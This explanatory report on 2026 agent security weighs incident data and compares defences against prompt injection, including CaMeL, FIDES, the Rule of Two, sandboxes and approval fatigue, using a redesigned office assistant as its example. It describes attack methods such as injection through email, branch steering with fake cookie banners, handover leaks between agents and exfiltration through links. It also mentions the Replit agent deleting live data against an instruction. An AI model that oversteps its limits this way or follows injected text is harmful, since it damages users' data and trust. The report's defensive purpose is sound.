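OWASP published a separate report on agents in June 2026, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. According to Help Net Security, the previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats, while this one cites catalogued vulnerabilities, suppliers' notices and reports of breaches. OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. These five have published the most security advisories:

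| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a platform for automating workflows | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

An advisory is a public notice about a flaw, so these counts show how many flaws were disclosed, but not how many of them criminals used. Claude Code has 22 advisories and Roo-Code has 11, which doesn't show that Claude Code is twice as dangerous. A project can have many advisories because its code is large, many researchers examine it, or its maintainers are open about mistakes. A project with none may not publish them.

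The projects also change too fast for many companies to check. Seven of them release a new version at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours.

According to Help Net Security's headline, injection causes most agent failures in production, which seems to contradict the incident data behind the August ranking. The article's main evidence is that OWASP links injection to six of the ten categories in its separate list of risks for agents. That count shows how many kinds of failure injection can contribute to, but doesn't measure how many failures it has caused. Some of the worst cases in the article did not require injection.

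### Design weaknesses and ordinary software flaws

In March 2026, an automated attack program called hackerbot-claw used a compromised setup of Trivy, a security tool, to steal the credential that LiteLLM's makers use to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM passes requests to language models, and dozens of agent frameworks depend on it. The attack program then uploaded two versions of LiteLLM with a backdoor, which were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were online. As with react-codeshift, some of these downloads were probably automated, so there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

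LiteLLM is an AI product, but the backdoor reached its users through a stolen credential, which could happen with any Python package. The design of language models played no part in that. The table sorts this and other cases by the evidence for harm and by cause.

| Case | Evidence of harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Real attack, nearly 47,000 downloads | Ordinary: stolen publishing credential |
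| postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service | Real attack | Ordinary: after 15 clean versions, the publisher added a line that stole data |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | Disclosed vulnerability | Ordinary: code approved familiar commands even if an attacker had changed what they would run |
| Codex CLI, CVE-2025-59532 | Disclosed vulnerability | Both: code let the model's output redraw the limits meant to contain the agent |
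| EchoLeak | Disclosed vulnerability, no known victims | Both: the model followed a stranger's email, and code missed a link |
| Replit | Confirmed deletion, data later recovered | Both: the model broke an instruction, and the software gave it access to live data |

The two real attacks in the table exploited ordinary weaknesses, and the Replit deletion involved no attacker. The cases that depended on a model following hostile text were demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities. Six well-known cases can't establish a general pattern, but they show why a total for "AI security incidents" is weak evidence about the design of language models.

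Such totals can even include crimes in which nobody attacked an AI product. OWASP's review of incidents from January to early April 2026 covers eight cases. The website Claw Times describes one of them as a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. Claude was the attackers' tool, so the case is not evidence about the safety of an assistant like Ingrid's.

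### How many deployments?

Calculating risk from the number of incidents requires dividing it by the number of applications in use or the number of tasks they perform, and nobody has either figure. Many companies don't even know which AI tools their staff use. IBM data cited in OWASP's June report indicates that only 37% of organisations have a policy for detecting tools adopted without approval.

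Without knowing how many agents are in use, we cannot tell whether a rise in incidents means that each agent has become riskier. If incidents double while the number of agents grows fourfold, each agent has become half as likely to cause one. This makes the rise of excessive agency hard to interpret. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. With more agents in use, failures involving them would have become more common even if each agent had stayed as safe as before.

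Many of the people who collect and interpret the data work for companies that sell security. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam, and security companies sponsor OWASP's project. OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) quotes a co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents, as saying that the vote and the data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti says the same in one place but elsewhere calls disclosure the only risk on which the vote and the data fully agree. These commercial interests don't make the figures wrong, and security companies see attacks that outsiders can't, but they also choose which of those attacks to publish.

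Ingrid's company could calculate a rate for its own assistant, because it can count how many outside emails the assistant reads and how many tool calls its code has blocked. If the assistant read 200,000 such emails in a year and the code blocked 40 messages to unknown addresses, the rate would be two per 10,000 emails. Some of the 40 might be ordinary model errors rather than attacks, and the rate would leave out attacks that only distorted a summary.

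## Which controls outside the model work, and what do they cost?

The code blocked 40 messages to unknown addresses by comparing each recipient with a list. A hostile email that changes the model's output can't change that comparison, so a deterministic control like this still works when an injection has succeeded.

Researchers can test a control outside the model without a working injection. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's run, as if the model had already followed a hostile text, and checks whether the surrounding software stops it. In 14 cases, the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. If a user has asked the assistant to send a message, a rule that only permits sending will also let the attacker's message through, so the rule has to cover the recipient and content as well.

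*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat language models as unreliable components, which computer security has long had to handle. It proposes provably separating instructions from data, using verifiable policies to grant only the rights a task needs, and controlling where information may flow. According to the paper, these measures should eliminate a large share of attacks, but only once researchers have solved several open problems.

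### Privileges that depend on whose text the model reads

David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For Ingrid's assistant, this means:

allowed actions = actions open to Ingrid ∩ actions open to everyone else whose text is in the context window

The sign ∩ means that an action must be on both lists. A colleague who edits the receiving procedure is allowed to search internal documents and write to the warehouse, so the assistant can still do both while it reads the procedure. A stranger isn't allowed to do either, so once his email is in the context window, the assistant can write Ingrid a summary but can't fetch the price agreement or send anything.

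Normal access rights don't achieve this, because the search for the price agreement ran under Ingrid's valid login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential can give access to a system without determining which actions are authorised.

The rule also blocks Ingrid's original request, because Halden's email is in the context window when the assistant should tell the warehouse about it, and Halden has no right to send internal messages. To keep that function, the developer has to separate the model that reads the email from the model that chooses the actions.

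### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It extends Willison's dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process, it would handle Ingrid's request like this:

1. A planning model receives her request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program: search the mail for Halden, find out whether the results confirm Thursday, and if so, send the warehouse the time.
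2. Ordinary code, called the interpreter, runs the program. It searches the mailbox and stores the three emails in a variable, which the planning model never reads.
3. The program passes the emails to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns only the values that the program asks for, such as "yes" and "ten o'clock".
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels, so a sentence containing "ten o'clock" is still marked as coming from an email.
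5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the developer examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. It allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

The labels and policies are necessary because an attacker can do harm without adding an action to the plan. Suppose Ingrid asks the assistant to send the price agreement to the address in Halden's latest email. The plan does what she asked, but an outsider who writes in Halden's name can supply the address. A policy can block the call because the address comes from an untrusted email.

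*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls can only follow paths in a program determined in advance by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A parameterised database query offers a similar guarantee. CaMeL's interpreter provides this guarantee, and the models remain as easy to mislead as before.

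### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in every setup. They set no policies, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plan. The last column gives results for multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL, which also protects messages between agents.

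| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The benefit is clearest for the two older models at the top of the table. GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks without CaMeL, so its row doesn't show whether CaMeL helps. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against the model. The test is not fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this study and the CaMeL paper.

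CaMeL made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better planning models may reduce the loss further, but it was still large in late 2026.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a worse result for CaMeL. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, while the competing system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have caused some of its failures.

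Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined arose because the planning model has to write the whole program before any data arrives. If Halden's email says that the delivery time is in an attached file, an ordinary agent can then open the file. With CaMeL, the agent can open it only if the planning model included that step in the program. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool description.

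A fixed plan can continue with the wrong data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program had no step that checked for this, so it used the substitute data.

### What lies outside the guarantee

If the model that reads the email is misled, it can still return "Friday" instead of "Thursday", and the program will send the warehouse the wrong day. Labels record that the value came from an email, but they can't show whether it is correct.

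An attacker can also choose which of a plan's existing branches the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Plans for these agents must handle login pages, pop-ups and failed clicks. In the paper, they averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

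Many plans included a step for handling cookie banners. The researchers drew a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The plan included this click, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a second model struggled to tell fake banners from real ones. Policies help little against this attack because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning.

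These agents also lost much of their usefulness. Foerster and colleagues report that large commercial models retained up to 57% of their performance, but they counted a task as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 28%. The protected agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as unprotected ones.

Faults in the interpreter can weaken the guarantee too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that CaMeL's label tracking is sound, and describes ways information leaks. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain one. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter still labels "no" as trusted, although the value depends on the email.

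The remaining successful attacks in the table all exploited a handover between agents. In a separate demonstration, a handover leaked data even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules. One agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hostile instruction. A coordinating agent put a summary of the details in its request to a third agent, which was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent's planning model received the whole request as user input and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

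Multi-CaMeL prevents this by splitting each request into a message and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool result, so data from tool results can be sent only as variables, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average. Ingrid's assistant would need the same arrangement to safely pass its mail summary to the agent that plans the warehouse's shifts.

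### Successors in 2026

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies when the program reaches it, whereas CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of possible paths, and software called a model checker tests whether any path breaks a rule, such as "no message leaves the company before Ingrid approves it". If one does, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model uses it to repair the program.

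This avoids running a plan that would fail at its last step. It also allows rules about what must eventually happen, for example that someone closes every incident ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT treats loops as if they could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

Microsoft has included a related method, FIDES, as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework for developers since May 2026. FIDES is based on *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025). Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports in a public repository. A hostile report contains instructions to read a file of secrets and publish the contents as a comment.

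FIDES lets the agent read the file but then labels everything in its context window as private. The function that posts comments accepts only public content, so the code blocks the comment or asks a person. By default, FIDES also hides outside text from the main model and has a model without tools process it.

The agent can choose each step after the previous one, which makes it more flexible than a fixed program. But in the tests on computer-operating agents, FIDES used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent because the planning model processed the full history at every step. Microsoft also notes that if a developer forgets to label a data source, FIDES treats its content as trusted and public, and that a single outside text makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it.

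The release shows that developers can now use this kind of control, but not how many do. All the CaMeL results above come from benchmarks, which don't measure how often office staff would need something the plan had left out.

### Six simpler designs

Many applications can use a more limited agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting what an agent can do so that, once it has read untrusted text, that text can't trigger any harmful action. They describe six patterns for doing this, and CaMeL uses the fifth.

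| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Returning tool results to the model, which only picks from a fixed list of actions | As a user, get it to pick a wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | Changing the list of actions after reading tool results | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Processing several documents together; each gets its own model without harmful tools | Mislead the model that reads his own document |
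| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | Any action that isn't in a program written beforehand | Change values in the program, or steer it between branches |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context window while the model writes its answer | Influence the step that uses the prompt, such as a database query |

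Map-reduce suits a task such as finding this month's invoices and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only "yes" or "no". An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but can't use it to make the agent open other files.

Context minimisation is a defence against hostile users. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application then deletes the customer's message, so the model's context contains only the search results when it writes the reply.

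### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker test for a design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only with supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, which describes only data theft. Meta's third property also includes making changes, so the rule covers an injection that makes an agent delete a mailbox without sending anything out.

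Ingrid's assistant has all three properties. Her company could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or restrict whom it writes to. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, the agent might search the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

Limiting the rule to one session leaves a gap if the application has a memory store, because a note planted in one session can take effect in a later one. To apply the rule properly, the developer has to count saving a note as a change and treat a note from an outsider as untrusted input.

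Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule restricts what agents can do, and that asking for approval shifts the burden to users, "which we know fails". Evoke gives no data showing that approval fails, but Meta itself says the rule can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta adds that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or false statements.

### How carefully do people approve actions?

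Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each worked on a coding task with an agent that asked permission for its commands. The researchers replaced the text of one request per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

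The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at their jobs. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But figures from real use are consistent with its findings. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with these requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, and the fall from 17% to 5% is better evidence of fatigue.

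Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections may have had nothing to do with security, but the figure suggests that people pay more attention to one large decision than to each of many small ones. CaMeL's program would suit this kind of review, because the application can show it to the user before any outside text has had an effect.

Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It uses another model, so it isn't a deterministic control. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, which keeps most hostile text away from it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic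 still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. It reduces the number of questions by making many harmful actions impossible. If a coding agent installs a malicious package under an invented name, the package can damage only what is inside the sandbox.

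Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. For instance, a coding agent needs network access to install packages from PyPI, but if it can contact any address, it can also send the company's code outside the company.

Developers usually compromise by allowing only a list of approved web addresses, but EchoLeak got past such a list by using an address on it. Meta suggests that an agent open only addresses that a trusted source returned, never one it composed itself. This stops the model from adding stolen text to an image's address.

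A little information can escape even then. An attacker who runs an approved site with 1,024 pages can get information from the agent's choice of page. Two such choices can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to reveal a six-digit price.

The limit must also apply wherever the request starts, since a restriction on the customer's own network would not have stopped ShadowLeak. The model must have no influence over the limits, unlike in the flawed version of Codex CLI. A sandbox that lets the agent send mail can't block only the wrong messages, so the developer also needs a rule about recipients and content.

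### Ingrid's assistant, redesigned

Ingrid's company could combine several of these controls. Ordinary code would then hold everything that has to stay true from one call to the next. Her rule about asking before sending would be a setting, each approval would be valid for one exact message, and Halden's bank details would be stored in the supplier database.

A model has no tools and can't save notes while outside mail is in its context window. The program that displays its summaries removes links and pictures so that data can't leak through them. For the delivery question, the model fills in a form with three fields: confirmed or not, a date in the next 14 days, and one of 24 half-hour slots. Code rejects any other output.

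After the reading model finishes, code inserts the date and time into a fixed sentence and sends it to the warehouse address listed in the staff directory. A hostile email can therefore lead to only 337 results, "not confirmed" or a confirmation for one of 336 slots (14 × 24). None of them contains a document or an outside address.

The outsider who posed as a freight company would no longer get the price agreement, but he could still try to make the warehouse expect a lorry at the wrong time. Code can make this harder by accepting only emails it can verify are from Halden, though someone who had broken into Halden's mail account would pass that check.

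The application logs every tool call with its arguments, the source of each value and the result of each rule. David C recommends watching for failed calls, since attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works.

The table shows what Ingrid gives up.

| Ingrid's request | Original assistant | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "If Halden has confirmed, tell the warehouse" | Does it in its own words | Does it in a fixed sentence |
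| "Summarise today's supplier mail" | Does it | Does it, without links or pictures |
| "Do what Halden asks in this email" | Does it | Summarises the email; Ingrid must state each action herself |
| "Follow the receiving procedure" | Reads the document and acts on it | Only carries out steps that a developer has turned into code |
| "Answer the supplier and attach our price list" | Sends the reply | Prepares a draft; Ingrid attaches the file and sends it |
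| "Remember what this supplier told us" | Saves a note | Asks Ingrid to enter it herself |

Routine requests still work, but open-ended ones lose most of their convenience. The developer also has to write a form and rules for each kind of routine request, and revise them when the work changes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of Ingrid's day consists of questions like the one about Thursday.

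Most of these controls deal with hostile instructions. The model's other properties call for different measures, most of which also rely on ordinary code.

| Property of the model | Main control | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| It generates answers and names instead of looking them up | Code checks names, account numbers and permissions against a reviewed list or database | The list may contain a mistake or a malicious entry, and the model can misstate a correct record |
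| Its claims have no origin that a reader can check | The application keeps its own log and compares exact values with their source | Code can't judge whether a summary is fair or a diagnosis is right |
| Nothing built into it ranks one part of the context window above another | Code fixes the permitted actions before the model reads outside text, and closes outbound channels while it does | False data can enter a permitted action or steer the choice between planned branches |
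| It keeps nothing between calls | Code stores rules, approvals and the origin and owner of each note | A false note can still mislead a later session if the application accepts it |
| Its knowledge stops at the training cutoff | The application looks up current facts in a maintained source | The source may be incomplete, and private or poisoned text stays in the weights |
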